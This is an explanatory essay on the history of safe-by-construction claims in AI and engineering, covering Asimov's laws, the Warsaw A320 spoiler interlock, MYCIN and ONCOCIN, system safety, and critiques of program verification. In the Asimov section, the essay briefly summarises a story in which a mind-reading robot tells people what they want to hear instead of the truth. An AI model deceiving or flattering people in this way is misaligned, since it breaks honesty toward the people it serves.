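# A history of safe-by-construction claims in AI, and where their guarantees failed or held

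## What a safe-by-construction claim says and how it can fail

Engineers call a system *safe by construction* when they claim that its design makes some class of harmful behaviour impossible, not just unlikely. In artificial intelligence, the idea goes back to the rule-based medical programs of the 1970s. Since then, researchers have made the claim, in stronger and weaker forms, for planning programs that are forbidden to choose certain actions, software meant to keep armed robots within the laws of war, automated cars, controllers that learn by trial and error, and most recently agents built on language models.

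The usual alternative is statistical. Developers train or tune a system until it does harm rarely enough. Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology writes in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that optimising a system towards an objective lowers the probability of unsafe output but never guarantees that the output will be safe. A safe-by-construction design would provide a proof that it will be.

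A complete safe-by-construction claim has four parts, though not everyone who makes one spells them all out. The first is a property that the system must satisfy, whose formal statement is called the *specification*. The second is a *formal model*, a mathematical description of the system and its surroundings. The third is a mechanism that enforces the property, often a *governor*, which checks each proposed action against rules and blocks or changes those that break them. The fourth is a proof, or at least an argument, that the property holds everywhere in the model when the mechanism is in place.

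The result is a *guarantee*, which is always conditional: if the stated assumptions are true of the world, the stated property always holds. If any of the assumptions are false, the property may or may not hold. No proof inside the model can settle whether the assumptions are true, because they are about things outside it, such as floors, sensors and people.

Suppose a delivery robot works in a warehouse whose floor is a grid of square cells, and the safety property is that it never enters a cell marked occupied. Before each move, a governor checks the target cell and cancels the move if the cell is marked. The proof is that the robot changes cells only by approved moves, and the governor approves no move into a marked cell. Suppose also that a camera-based detector places the marks and misses a person in 1 of every 1,000 encounters. Over 10,000 encounters, the robot never breaks its rule,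 but it puts about ten people at risk (10,000 × 1/1,000) because their cells are unmarked. If the misses are independent, the chance of no misses in 10,000 encounters is 0.999 to the power 10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. Auditing the governor's log would not reveal the misses, because every move in it is legal.

### Five gaps between the model and the world

The detector's misses are one kind of mismatch between a formal model and the system's environment. Five kinds recur in the history of these designs, and the warehouse robot can illustrate them all.

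- *Specification gap*: the property that the designers proved is not the safety that people wanted. The robot never enters an occupied cell, but it parks across a fire exit.
- *Perception gap*: the symbols the rules work on do not match what is in front of the sensors. The detector leaves a cell unmarked although someone is crouching in it.
- *Model gap*: the world, or other agents in it, behave in ways the formal model excludes. In the model people stand still while the robot moves, and a worker steps into the cell just after the check.
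- *Implementation gap*: the running code, hardware or configuration differs from what the designers proved. An installer sets the cell width to two metres where the proof assumed one.
- *Scope gap*: harm comes through a part, a use or a user that the guarantee never covered. A box slides off the robot's shelf onto a person in the next cell.

The boundaries between the gaps are not sharp, and one accident can involve several. More proof does not close most of them. In *Challenges for Designing Intelligent Systems for Safety Critical Applications* (2000), Chris Harper, a doctoral researcher at the University of the West of England, argued that developers learn from formal methods "how to define a system, not what system to define". Given a specification already known to be satisfactory, Harper wrote, developers can derive a program from it without adding errors, but they cannot use the proof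 to show that the specified behaviour was right. Even the implementation gap, which looks the most technical of the five, involves a philosophical dispute about whether a proof can establish anything about a physical machine.

### Asimov's laws

The best-known safe-by-construction design is fictional. Isaac Asimov formulated three Laws of Robotics with the editor John W. Campbell in 1940, and they first appeared in the story "Runaround" in 1942. Under the First Law, a robot may not injure a human being or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. The Second Law requires it to obey human orders, except where these conflict with the First. The Third requires it to protect its own existence, as far as the other two allow. In the stories, engineers build the laws into the robots' "positronic brains". Clarke (1993) explains in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics* that this circuitry physically prevents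 a robot from breaking its laws, whereas a citizen can break the laws of a country.

The plots of Asimov's robot stories still depend on the Three Laws going wrong. In one story, a human orders a robot to pull a bar "firmly", and the robot, far stronger than a person, bends the bar and wrecks the controls of an experiment. In another, a mind-reading robot treats hurt feelings as harm, so it tells people what they want to hear instead of the truth. In a late novel, the First Law protects only those who fit the designers' definition of a human being, which the designers can make as narrow as they like. Asimov wrote that there was "just enough ambiguity in the Three Laws" to keep him supplied with conflicts for new stories.

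Roboticists have sometimes taken the laws more literally than their author did, and from 1994 some researchers tried to formalise the First Law for planning programs. Robin Murphy, who works on rescue robots, recalled a cruder attempt in a 2009 CRASAR blog post, *Beyond Asimov; The Three Laws of Responsible Robotics*. A researcher told the press that a robot met the First Law because it could avoid people, but it was actually avoiding sources of heat. Murphy names neither the researcher nor the machine, so this is only an anecdote, but it is a clear example of a perception gap. Because the sensor measured temperature, the robot would avoid people only while they were warmer than their surroundings. It also had no way to follow the "inaction" half of the law, which would require it to notice danger and respond.

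### The Warsaw landing

On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 from Frankfurt ran off the end of the runway at Warsaw. The accident involved an interlock, which is logic that blocks an action until certain conditions hold, but no AI. It has the same structure as the warehouse example, and investigators measured it second by second.

An A320 slows after landing partly with ground spoilers, panels that rise from the wing and destroy its lift, and thrust reversers on the engines. Both are dangerous in the air, so the aircraft has to detect that it is on the ground before either can work. The Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994) describes the test. Once selected, the spoilers would extend only if the shock absorbers of both main landing gears were compressed, which took a load of at least 6,300 kg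 on each, or if the wheels of both gears were turning faster than the equivalent of 72 knots. Only the compression condition applied to the reversers. The wheel brakes had a separate condition that depended on wheel speed.

The crew expected windshear, a sudden change of wind, and came in about 20 knots faster than normal, as their airline's manual allowed. The tower had reported a light wind from ahead and to the right. But a storm front was crossing the airfield, and the aircraft had a tailwind well above its 10-knot limit. The pilots banked right against the crosswind they expected. The right main gear touched down 770 metres along a 2,800-metre runway that was covered in water, and the nose gear followed three seconds later. The left main gear registered contact nine seconds after the right, at 1,525 metres. The spoilers and reversers stayed locked until then, and the wheel brakes took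 about four seconds more. The aircraft left the runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment 90 metres beyond it. Of the 70 people on board, one pilot and one passenger died.

For those nine seconds the aircraft was on the runway in the sense the interlock's designers cared about, and it needed its spoilers open, but the interlock's test still came out false. Clive Leyman, formerly responsible for A320 landing-gear engineering at British Aerospace, worked out why in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence* (1996). He calculated that at 149 knots the wings were still carrying 49.5 tonnes, which left 9.3 tonnes on the wheels. Compressing both shock absorbers takes 12.6 tonnes, so even a landing with the wings level would have met a delay, which he estimated at about four seconds. The alternative test, based on wheel speed, also failed because the tyres were aquaplaning and never spun up.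 The design gave the pilots no way to override the lock-out.

Accounts disagree about how much the logic was to blame. The Main Commission put the crew's decisions first among the causes and listed the design only as something that affected the crew's actions, though it recommended that Airbus study an emergency override. Höhl and Ladkin (1997) objected that the report's conclusions omitted some fundamental causal factors described in its body. Harper argued that the design was not flawed, because braking with the weight unevenly spread can swing an aircraft off the side of the runway. That defence is weakened by its mistaken assumption that the weight sensors controlled the wheel brakes.

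Leyman calculated that if the logic had accepted one main gear plus the nose gear, as on the later A330 and A340, the aircraft would have stopped between 2,510 and 2,745 metres from the start of the runway, depending on what else one changes in the calculation. Either distance would have avoided the accident, though the longer one only just. The aircraft would have stopped sooner, at about 2,225 metres, if it had stayed within the speed and tailwind limits in the airline's manual, and at about 2,350 metres if it had not aquaplaned. Leyman thought it unhelpful to single out one cause. Leyman also identified a hidden assumption about speed, which was that the logic worked only up to 23 knots above the normal approach speed. The airline let its pilots add 20 knots, but the aircraft was flying 29 knots above the normal speed as it came down through 50 feet, just past the start of the runway.

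Regulators eventually changed the test. A French order, the DGAC's *Activation of the spoiler function "phased lift dumping" (PLD)* (1996), gave airlines twelve months to activate a new spoiler function. The corresponding American proposal, the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus Model A320 and A321 Series Airplanes* (1997), describes the function as partially opening the spoilers when only one main gear is compressed. The FAA estimated the cost at $1,020 for each of 132 aircraft and adopted the rule in February 1998. Neither authority mentioned Warsaw, but both cited delayed braking in strong crosswinds or on contaminated runways as their reason.

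### Safety as a property of the whole system

Nothing in the Warsaw interlock broke. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, has based much of her work on accidents of this kind. She works in system safety, a field that aerospace engineers began in the 1950s for American intercontinental missiles, as she recounts in MIT News' *Q&A with Nancy Leveson*. Her book *Engineering a Safer World* treats safety and reliability as separate properties, either of which can be present without the other. A component is reliable if it meets its requirements under the conditions assumed for it, and a system is safe if it causes no unacceptable loss.

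Leveson's example is almost the reverse of Warsaw. As the Mars Polar Lander descended, its legs unfolded and produced spurious signals, as expected. The software treated the signals as a touchdown and shut off the engines while the craft was still in the air. The legs and the software both met their specifications. *System safety engineering* (2014), a blog post on Leveson's book, quotes her conclusion from cases like this that "safety is a system property, not a component property".

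Dobbe applies the argument to AI, using four conditions that Leveson sets for any controller. The controller needs a goal that includes the safety constraints, the ability to act on the process it controls, the ability to observe that process, and an adequate model of it. Three of these correspond closely to gaps in the list above. A wrong goal is a specification gap, poor observation is a perception gap, and a bad model is a model gap. The ability to act corresponds only loosely to the implementation gap. The scope gap has no counterpart among the four conditions because it depends on where the analyst draws the boundary of the system. Dobbe wants that boundary to include operators, the people affected and the institutions around them.

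One of his cases is the May 2016 crash of a Tesla near Williston, Florida, which killed Joshua Brown while Autopilot was on. American investigators found that the system was not designed to identify a truck crossing the car's path and could not do so, and that its design let drivers disengage from driving for long periods. A proof about the braking software would not have addressed either problem.

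Dobbe still sees value in guarantees for components, and recommends combining learned systems with guarantees from control theory and with social and technical fail-safe measures. But the system view rules out the step from "this component cannot do X" to "X cannot happen". As the system boundary widens, less of what lies inside it can be described mathematically, and system-safety analysts mostly produce lists of hazards and constraints, not theorems. In a typical example, *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) applies Leveson's method of hazard analysis to a published safety argument for an AI system and produces a list of unsafe control actions, with scenarios that could lead to them. Negri (2026), who heads a robotics safety centre at Amazon, told a workshop at MIT that classical safety standards assume that behaviour is fully specified at design time, that engineers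 can enumerate faults, and that validation happens only once. He thinks none of these assumptions holds for learning robots in fleets of a million or more.

### Four outcomes

Saying that a conditional guarantee "failed" is too imprecise. Some guarantees were *false*, meaning the stated assumptions held but the property did not. This happened either because the proof contained a mistake or because the claim covered a running product that did not match its design. The guarantee for the heat-avoiding robot was false in this sense, at least as its maker described it to the press. A narrower claim about avoiding warm objects might well have been true.

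Other guarantees were *true but aimed at the wrong property*. At Warsaw, the spoilers and reversers stayed shut while the test for "on the ground" was false, as the designers intended. The design kept them from opening in flight, but the harm came from their staying shut on the runway. The warehouse robot's guarantee is *true only in the model*. It covers roughly the property people want, but it depends on an assumption about the detector that does not hold in the real world.

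The remaining guarantees were *never tested in use*. Asimov's laws are the extreme case, but many real designs also stopped at a simulation or a laboratory demonstration, and their lack of recorded failures is easy to mistake for success. A short trial provides little more evidence. If the warehouse robot encounters 1,000 people, using the same detector that misses one person in a thousand, there is a 37 per cent chance that it will not miss anybody.

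## 1972–2000: Rule-based expert systems in medicine

An expert system is a program meant to reproduce a specialist's judgement in a narrow field. The best-known medical one is MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford University began in 1972 to advise doctors on antibiotics, first for blood infections and later for meningitis. MYCIN had no separate component to override its advice, and nobody offered a proof that the advice was safe. Its designers relied on the weaker idea that doctors could trust a program whose knowledge consisted of rules they could read, question and correct.

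### How MYCIN reached its advice

MYCIN's medical knowledge consisted of several hundred if-then rules. For example, if a bacterium is gram-positive (it keeps a particular laboratory stain), is round and grows in chains, there is suggestive evidence (strength 0.7) that it is a streptococcus.

A separate part of the program, the inference engine, applied the rules by *backward chaining*, which means working from the question back to the evidence. To choose a treatment, it first had to identify the likely organisms, so it gathered every rule that could help identify an organism and tested each rule's conditions. To test a condition, it first tried any other rules that could establish it, and if there were none, it prompted the doctor for the information.

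Medical evidence is rarely conclusive, so MYCIN attached a *certainty factor* to each conclusion, from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). If the least certain of the three conditions in the streptococcus rule has a factor of 0.8, the program multiplies this by the rule's strength, 0.7, to get 0.56. A second rule that supports the same conclusion with a factor of 0.4 raises the total to 0.56 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.56), or about 0.74. These numbers came from experts' own sense of how strongly one finding supports another, and are not probabilities.

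When MYCIN asked a question, the doctor could type WHY to see the rule behind it, or type HOW to see the rules behind a conclusion. In *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984), John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", counted these explanations among MYCIN's main innovations, because they let the doctor decide whether to accept the advice. A companion program, TEIRESIAS, helped experts trace a wrong diagnosis to the rules responsible and change them.

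MYCIN's builders made modest claims. Shortliffe, van Melle and colleagues (1976) wrote that it could explain its recommendations and that specialists could easily correct its knowledge, but that its reliability and effectiveness needed further evaluation before routine clinical use. Others were less careful. Allen Newell, another founder of the field, complained in a foreword to the MYCIN team's book that people were stretching the label "expert system" to cover any applied program with a vague connection to AI and "pretentions of success". Some of the specialists McCarthy consulted would have let a company sell MYCIN on cassette to doctors with microcomputers, as long as someone kept its knowledge up to date.

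Readable rules protect patients only if the reader can recognise a bad one. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* describes engineers helping experts to build a system that other people then use for advice. The team expected MYCIN to be most valuable to doctors with little experience of the infection they were treating, who are also the least likely to notice a wrong or missing rule.

### The blinded evaluation of 1979

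An early test of MYCIN on blood infections gave encouraging results, but they were hard to interpret because the judges knew which advice came from the program and disagreed about the best treatment. Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, reported a test in which the judges did not know which advice was MYCIN's. A doctor unfamiliar with the program's methods picked ten past cases of meningitis from a county hospital's records. All were hard to diagnose, and they included viral, bacterial, fungal and tuberculous infections. Five members of Stanford's infectious-disease faculty, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment for every case from a written summary, and MYCIN received the same information. Including the treatment each patient had actually received, there were ten prescriptions per case.

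Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all 100 prescriptions without knowing that a program had written some of them. A prescription counted as acceptable if the specialist thought it equivalent to their own or a reasonable alternative.

| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings (of 80) | Cases acceptable to most evaluators (of 10) | Cases where the drugs missed a treatable pathogen (of 10) |
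|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Five faculty members | 34 to 50 (42.5–62.5%) | 3 to 5 | 0 or 1 each |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN came first, but its lead over the best faculty member was two ratings out of 80. The significance test (p < 0.01) showed only that the ten prescribers were not all equally good, not that MYCIN was better than the specialists. In the three cases where MYCIN's prescription lacked majority approval, it had prescribed penicillin alone, and at least half of the evaluators wanted two drugs. MYCIN also prescribed drugs sparingly. Like MYCIN, the hospital's own doctors never missed a treatable pathogen, but they managed this partly by giving several broad-spectrum drugs at once, and in six cases they gave two or three where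 one or none would have been enough.

The last column matters most for safety, but ten cases are too few to establish much about it. Even if the cases had been a random sample, no misses in ten would be compatible with a true miss rate of up to 26 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. Yu and colleagues added that tests on several hundred other cases had confirmed the program's competence, but gave no scores for them. The evaluators also accepted, on average, only 55.5 per cent of the faculty specialists' prescriptions. A guarantee would have required a specification of the right treatment, and nobody could have written one with so little agreement on what the right treatment was.

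Doctors never adopted MYCIN for routine use. Yu and colleagues had left open whether doctors would accept it, how it would affect patients, what it would cost and what its legal status would be. When McCarthy asked specialists whether it was ready, some objected that its knowledge would go out of date. Legionnaires' disease, for example, was understood only after the program was finished, and MYCIN returned "unrecognized response" when a user typed in the name of a new bacterium. Others said that it was nowhere near usable because it could not detect when a case was beyond its limits. McCarthy suspected that this second objection partly reflected programmers' low opinion of users, but he also gave the best-known example supporting it.

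### McCarthy's cholera patient

If a user told MYCIN that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, it recommended two weeks of tetracycline, an antibiotic, and nothing else. McCarthy wrote that this would presumably kill the bacteria, but that most likely "the patient will be dead of cholera long before that". Cholera kills through fluid loss, sometimes within hours, so the urgent treatment is to replace the fluid.

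McCarthy presented the case as an example of MYCIN failing to detect its own limits. A likely cause is the narrow range of concepts it could represent, which he described separately. Its rules covered bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments, but not illness or death, so no rule could account for the possibility that a patient would die before a treatment worked.

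This is a specification gap. MYCIN's task was to find drugs that act against the likely organisms, and tetracycline does act against cholera, but people wanted the patient to survive. One could also call it a scope gap, since the designers intended MYCIN for blood infections and meningitis. A check that rejected intestinal infections would have caught this case, but the program would still have had no term for death, and the same error could still occur within the intended scope whenever a patient needed something more urgently than an antibiotic.

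Reading the rules would not have helped much. A doctor who typed HOW would have seen a chain of medically reasonable rules and would have had to notice what was missing. McCarthy expected doctors to manage this, because any physician knows that the diarrhoea needs treatment. He thought MYCIN did reasonably well "provided the user has common sense and understands the program's limitations". The example involved no patient, and under a competent doctor probably none would have come to harm. Still, the cholera advice was a more dangerous failure than the reply to a new bacterium, because it looked like any other recommendation.

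### Checking a rule base for gaps and contradictions

Members of the same Stanford group tried to automate part of the search for errors. They were building ONCOCIN, an expert system that advised doctors at the university's cancer clinic on patients in experimental treatment programmes, where a written protocol sets the doses and the reasons for changing them. *Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System* (Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe, 1982) describes a program that checked ONCOCIN's rules for faults without running any patient cases. For each group of rules that set the same quantity in the same context, the program listed every combination of their conditions and worked out which rules applied to each.

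The example is the dose of cytoxan, a chemotherapy drug, when doctors give it as part of the drug combination CVP. The rules depend on three yes-or-no conditions, so there are eight possible cases. Rule 76 is a default that applies only when no ordinary rule does.

| Do blood counts call for a lower dose? | First chemotherapy cycle? | First cycle after radiation? | Rule in effect | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
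| No | Yes | Yes | 80 | None |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 67 and 667 | Redundancy |
| No | Yes | No | 76 | None |
| Yes | Yes | No | None | Missing rule |
| No | No | Yes | 82 | None |
| Yes | No | Yes | 69 and 600 | Conflict |
| No | No | No | 76 | None |
| Yes | No | No | None | Missing rule |

The conflict is a hazard because Rule 69 lowers the dose based on the patient's blood counts and Rule 600 does not. ONCOCIN stopped at the first rule that succeeded, so the dose would have depended on the order it tried the rules in. The redundancy is harmless until someone edits one of the two rules and forgets the other. In a system with certainty factors, it would matter immediately because the program would count the same evidence twice, so two copies of a rule with strength 0.7 would give a certainty of 0.91.

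While the team was building ONCOCIN, the checker found missing rules that the cancer specialist had overlooked, and conflicts that mostly came from rules filed under the wrong context. The paper gives no counts. Some of the checker's suggestions were meaningless because it could not tell that some combinations, such as a pregnant man, do not occur, so an expert had to judge each suggestion.

A rule base can pass this check and still be wrong. If the experts repaired all four faults in the table, and someone then typed 2,500 milligrams per square metre into Rule 80 where the protocol has 250, the dose would be ten times too high. The checker would find no fault, because every row would still have a single rule in effect. The checker also misses conditions that no rule mentions. If the dose ought to depend on the patient's kidneys but no rule refers to them, the table has no column for kidneys.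 MYCIN's cholera advice was wrong in this second way.

### Rushby's report for NASA

John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, reviewed these methods for NASA, which was interested in AI assistants for airliner cockpits. Rushby (1988), in *Quality Measures and Assurance for AI Software*, thought the checkers were too weak even for their own limited purpose. One of them was Lockheed's CHECK, which, according to *Checking a Knowledge-Based System for Consistency and Completeness*, extended the search to unnecessary conditions and circular chains of rules. But CHECK compared rules in pairs, and a contradiction can involve more than two. Rushby's example includes these four:

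- If P or Q, conclude A.
- If Q or R, conclude B.
- If A, conclude D.
- If B, conclude not-D.

No two of these rules have the same conditions and opposite conclusions, which was CHECK's test for a conflict. Yet whenever Q is true, the system concludes both D and not-D. A table like ONCOCIN's would flag the last two rules, but it would flag them even if A and B could never be true together. Rushby also complained that none of the checkers came with a formal definition of consistency, and Rushby and Whitehurst (1989) developed one in a second report for NASA.

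Rushby's deeper objection was that the checkers found faults without addressing their cause. If such crude tools kept finding faults, he argued, rule bases were probably full of faults that the tools could not find. He cited a comparison of two systems for diagnosing electrical failures in a satellite. Engineers had written the first by hand, as 110 rules. A checker found seven problems in it, and it diagnosed 10 of 14 simulated failures correctly. A program had generated the second, with 75 rules, from a model of how the satellite's electrical system worked. The checker found no problems in this system, which diagnosed all 14 failures and took half as long to develop. Fourteen failures on one satellite are a small test, but Rushby recommended that developers of critical applications abandon rule-based systems that had no causal model behind them.

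That advice was hard to follow in medicine. Rushby gave medical diagnosis as an example of a field where even the experts' knowledge is relatively superficial, so there was little prospect of building anything other than rule-based systems. He also noted that, according to folklore in the field, people who use such aids either rely on them completely or ignore them, which weakened the hope that doctors would catch the program's mistakes.

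Rushby's most useful proposal was to split the specification in two. The *desired competency* of a system is how well it should perform, which developers can often define only by comparison with human experts. The *minimum competency* is how badly it is allowed to perform, which developers may be able to state precisely. For example, SRI had built an expert system that planned how to load army equipment onto transport aircraft. The best loading plan is hard to define, but the aircraft must stay balanced at every stage, even while its crew moves heavy equipment around inside and drops it by parachute, and a separate program can calculate whether it will. Rushby hoped that developers might sometimes also prove mathematically that every plan the system could produce would meet such a requirement. In a workshop paper from the same year, *Validation and Testing of Knowledge-Based Systems*, Rushby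 (1988) called "how badly can it fail?" the question that matters for many systems.

This is a narrow safe-by-construction claim, and it suits some dangers better than others. A minimum requirement for MYCIN might be that it never recommends a drug to which the patient is known to be allergic, which a programmer could check in a few lines of code. A requirement that it never overlooks a problem more urgent than the infection would be much harder to state, because it covers most of medicine.

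### John Fox on soundness and safety

John Fox, a psychologist at the Imperial Cancer Research Fund in London, worked on cases that rule checkers could not catch, where the rules are correct but the advice is dangerous. In a 1990 editorial he wrote that inference alone is not enough for any practical application of AI. A decision also depends on the possible harms and benefits of each action, and on how much information one needs to choose safely among them.

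In the early 1990s Fox set up the Rigorously Engineered Decisions (RED) project. Fox, Hammond and colleagues (1994), in *Expert systems for safety-critical applications*, distinguished *intrinsic safety*, which concerns the integrity of the knowledge base and of the programs that apply it, from *consequential safety*, which concerns what happens if someone follows the advice. Advice may be unsafe even when the knowledge base contains no demonstrable errors and the software runs as intended, because medical knowledge is incomplete and often uncertain. Fox's later work calls the first property soundness and the second safety. In these terms, the checker for ONCOCIN tested part of a system's soundness, and McCarthy's cholera patient was a problem of safety.

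To address soundness, the RED team adapted formal methods from software engineering to specify and verify knowledge bases. For safety, they looked for general rules about avoiding harm and designed a decision procedure to apply them explicitly. This work led to the domino model, an architecture that derives goals from beliefs about the patient. It then generates options for reaching each goal, assembles arguments for and against each option, selects one option, and turns it into a plan of action. Because the arguments are explicit, a safety rule can count against an option that is otherwise medically correct, or can create a new goal.

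A general safety rule might state that if a condition could kill the patient before the treatment works, the system must deal with that threat first. For the cholera patient, this rule would create the goal of replacing lost fluid, even if the designers had not thought of cholera when they wrote it. But someone would still need to have told the system that cholera can kill quickly, and how. Such rules reduce the number of dangers that designers must foresee individually, but they depend on medical knowledge that the system may lack.

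Fox and his colleague Subrata Das set out the whole approach in *Safe and Sound: Artificial Intelligence in Hazardous Applications* (2000). The book presents PROforma, a language in which developers describe medical care as a network of decisions, plans, actions and requests for information. Each task can have conditions that must hold before and after it, and a plan can have conditions for abandoning it. In *Safety in AI decision making and planning systems* (2001), an announcement of the book, Fox explained that he and Das had wanted design tools with a formal foundation strong enough to provide "some guarantees of quality and integrity". These are guarantees of soundness. Fox also promised methods for managing hazards, but he did not guarantee that patients would be safe.

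Fox and Thomson (2003) later wrote in *Clinical Decision Support Systems* that nobody can prove, even in principle, that a computer's medical knowledge is clinically complete or objectively correct. A high-quality system that works exactly as intended "can still give bad clinical advice", for example when a patient has an unusual combination of conditions. They recommended that developers search systematically for hazards before they start, record in a "safety case" how the design deals with each one, and in some applications add "guardian" functions, in effect governors, that watch for dangerous decisions and can intervene. The goal was to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable", with more effort where the potential harm to patients was greater.

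Their provisional risk scale still ranked harm through omission below harm through action. The highest level was for systems whose advice could itself injure a patient, for example by recommending an unsuitable drug. The second was for systems that might neglect a situation needing further treatment. MYCIN's advice on cholera would probably belong on the second level, although following it and doing nothing else could be fatal.

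### Clinical success without active safety management

Unlike MYCIN, programs written in PROforma reached routine use. *The CREDO stack*, Fox's review of his own research programme, lists trials in drug prescribing, genetic risk assessment, the interpretation of medical images, childhood leukaemia and breast cancer. Fox reports that every trial up to then had found measurable improvements in clinical decisions, some of them dramatic. In a 2012 study of teams treating breast cancer, the system's recommendations followed best practice significantly more often than the teams did alone. General practitioners in New Zealand used PROforma programs for common conditions such as childhood asthma, and the British National Health Service ran a symptom checker built with the same technology.

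Fox gives no effect sizes for these benefits. They are evidence that decisions improved overall, but not that safety rules prevented dangerous ones. Fox and Thomson acknowledged that developers of clinical systems had so far cared more about effectiveness than safety. One exception among researchers, *Patient Safety in Guideline-Based Decision Support for Hypertension Management*, classifies the errors that might arise from ATHENA, a system that advises on drugs for high blood pressure, and describes design features meant to minimise them.

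Commercial suppliers mostly did not adopt active safety management, in which the system monitors for hazards while running. Fox explained why in an interview with Luke Muehlhauser, *John Fox on AI safety*. He had assumed that AI would be like medicine, where companies must show that drugs and equipment are safe and effective before selling them, but he came to see this as naive. He said suppliers concentrated on getting and keeping customers. Proving that a product is safe is expensive, and the attempt may reveal that the product is less effective than its maker claims. Fox also found software developers remarkably confident that the worst case would never happen, or that it would be someone else's responsibility if it did.

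This is one disappointed participant's account, and the suppliers might have told it differently, but it fits the legal position that Fox and Thomson described in 2003. They knew of no court case that settled who was responsible when a decision-support system gave bad advice. Many suppliers relied on disclaimers, although Fox and Thomson obtained a legal opinion that these offer limited protection. Fox concluded that the AI business would probably need regulation much like the drug industry's, and urged researchers to help design it before others did.

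## 1979–2026: What proofs of software have and have not guaranteed

The formal methods that John Fox adapted for medical knowledge bases came from *program verification*, the effort to prove mathematically that a program meets its specification. Tony Hoare, one of the field's founders, wrote in 1969 that programming is an exact science because everything a program will do can, in principle, be deduced from its text alone. Any safe-by-construction design that runs on a computer needs something like this, since good rules don't protect anyone if the code misapplies them. Between 1979 and 1988, three papers argued on different grounds that verification could not deliver what its supporters promised. Engineers have since put verified software into service, and other people have tried hard to break it, so the arguments can now be compared with how the software has held up.

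### Proofs that nobody reads

Mathematicians rarely write formal proofs, in which every step follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule of logic. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem through a social process in which colleagues hear the proof at a blackboard, referees and readers look for mistakes, and other people use the result and generalise it. Errors can still survive this process. Alfred Kempe's proof that four colours are enough for any map stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the flaw. American and Japanese topologists once announced contradictory results about the same object and exchanged proofs, and neither team could find the other's mistake.

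De Millo and colleagues argued that a proof about a program gets no such attention because it is long and contains no interesting ideas. They imagined a 300-line program with a 20,000-line proof, which nobody would ever read and users would have to take on faith.

Their other objections concern the programs themselves. Requirements start out informal, so nobody can prove that a specification expresses them correctly. Specifications of working systems are also enormous and keep changing. The French national railway's payroll involved more than 3,000 pay rates. Changing a single line of code may invalidate a proof. And designers who believe that a system cannot fail tend to remove its safeguards, so when it does fail, it fails badly. De Millo and colleagues called this the Titanic effect, and saw an early sign of it in the notes on Euclid, a programming language for verified software. Euclid's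 designers had made no special provision for run-time errors because they expected people to verify every program.

The computer scientist Leslie Lamport replied in a *Letter to the Editor* that year. He later said the paper made excellent observations but set up a false choice between ignoring verification and believing its most naive supporters, of whom he admitted there were quite a few. The complaint has persisted. *A Polemical Overreach?* (Lipton, 2019) takes its title from a verdict on the paper by an unnamed colleague of Harry Lewis, the Harvard computer scientist who was including it in a collection of classics.

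The objection that nobody would read program proofs lost much of its force when computers began to check them. In a proof assistant such as HOL, which Mike Gordon developed at Cambridge in the 1980s, a person directs the proof and the program carries out each step, allowing only those that the logic permits. Nobody has to read a million steps, though people do have to trust the proof assistant. Because many people use it for many proofs, it can attract the scrutiny that De Millo and colleagues thought no program proof would get. They had considered automation, but mostly machines that would find proofs unaided, which they thought was out of the question. Proof assistants don't affect their point about informal requirements, because a proof still starts from whatever specification someone supplies.

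### The moon over Greenland

On 5 October 1960, the American missile-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The people who met to assess the threat did not believe the report because the system was new, international tension was not especially high, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. The station's radar was picking up its own signals reflected from the rising moon.

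In *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), Brian Cantwell Smith, who worked at Xerox and taught philosophy at Stanford, thought that a proof that the software was correct would not have prevented the alarm at Thule. Designers begin with a simplified model of the world and write both the specification and the program in its terms. A correctness proof shows that the program agrees with the specification. It doesn't show whether the model fits the world, and Smith said there was no theory at all of that fit. The designers at Thule had not thought of the moon, so a specification based on their model would have left it out, and the proof could still have succeeded.

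A specification can also fail to express what its author wants, even in pure arithmetic. Smith imagined a programmer who wants to factor a number C and specifies that the program must produce A and B such that A × B = C. The finished program meets this specification by returning 1 and C for every number, so given 14 it returns 1 and 14. If the programmer then rules out 1, the program may return −1 and −14.

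Smith proposed that computer scientists call the result of such a proof *relative consistency* instead of "correctness". He added that simulations can't show whether a model fits the world either, because programmers build them from models too. Only use in the real setting tests that fit. This mattered in 1985 because the United States was planning a missile shield that could never be tested realistically. The shield would need at least 10 million lines of code, while researchers could then verify programs of only a few hundred lines.

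In *Fetzer*, a 2019 post to a system-safety mailing list, David Crocker argued that a specification should contain far fewer errors than its program, because it is usually much shorter and written in a language designed with safety in mind. That is plausible for mistakes in writing down what one meant, such as the one in the factoring example, but writing a shorter specification would not have led anyone at Thule to consider the moon. Smith saw some use in proofs, because trying to construct one often exposes muddled thinking about the model. He also expected models to work better in orderly fields, such as warehouse stock, flight paths and blood infections, MYCIN's original subject.

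### Whether a proof can cover a machine

In *Program verification* (1988), the philosopher James Fetzer made the more sweeping claim that verification, as a completely reliable way to guarantee how programs will perform, "is not even a theoretical possibility". He argued that people can prove things about an algorithm with certainty because it is an abstract object. But a program running on a computer is part of a physical process, and what it does depends on circuits. In his view, people know about those circuits only through experience, which never gives certainty.

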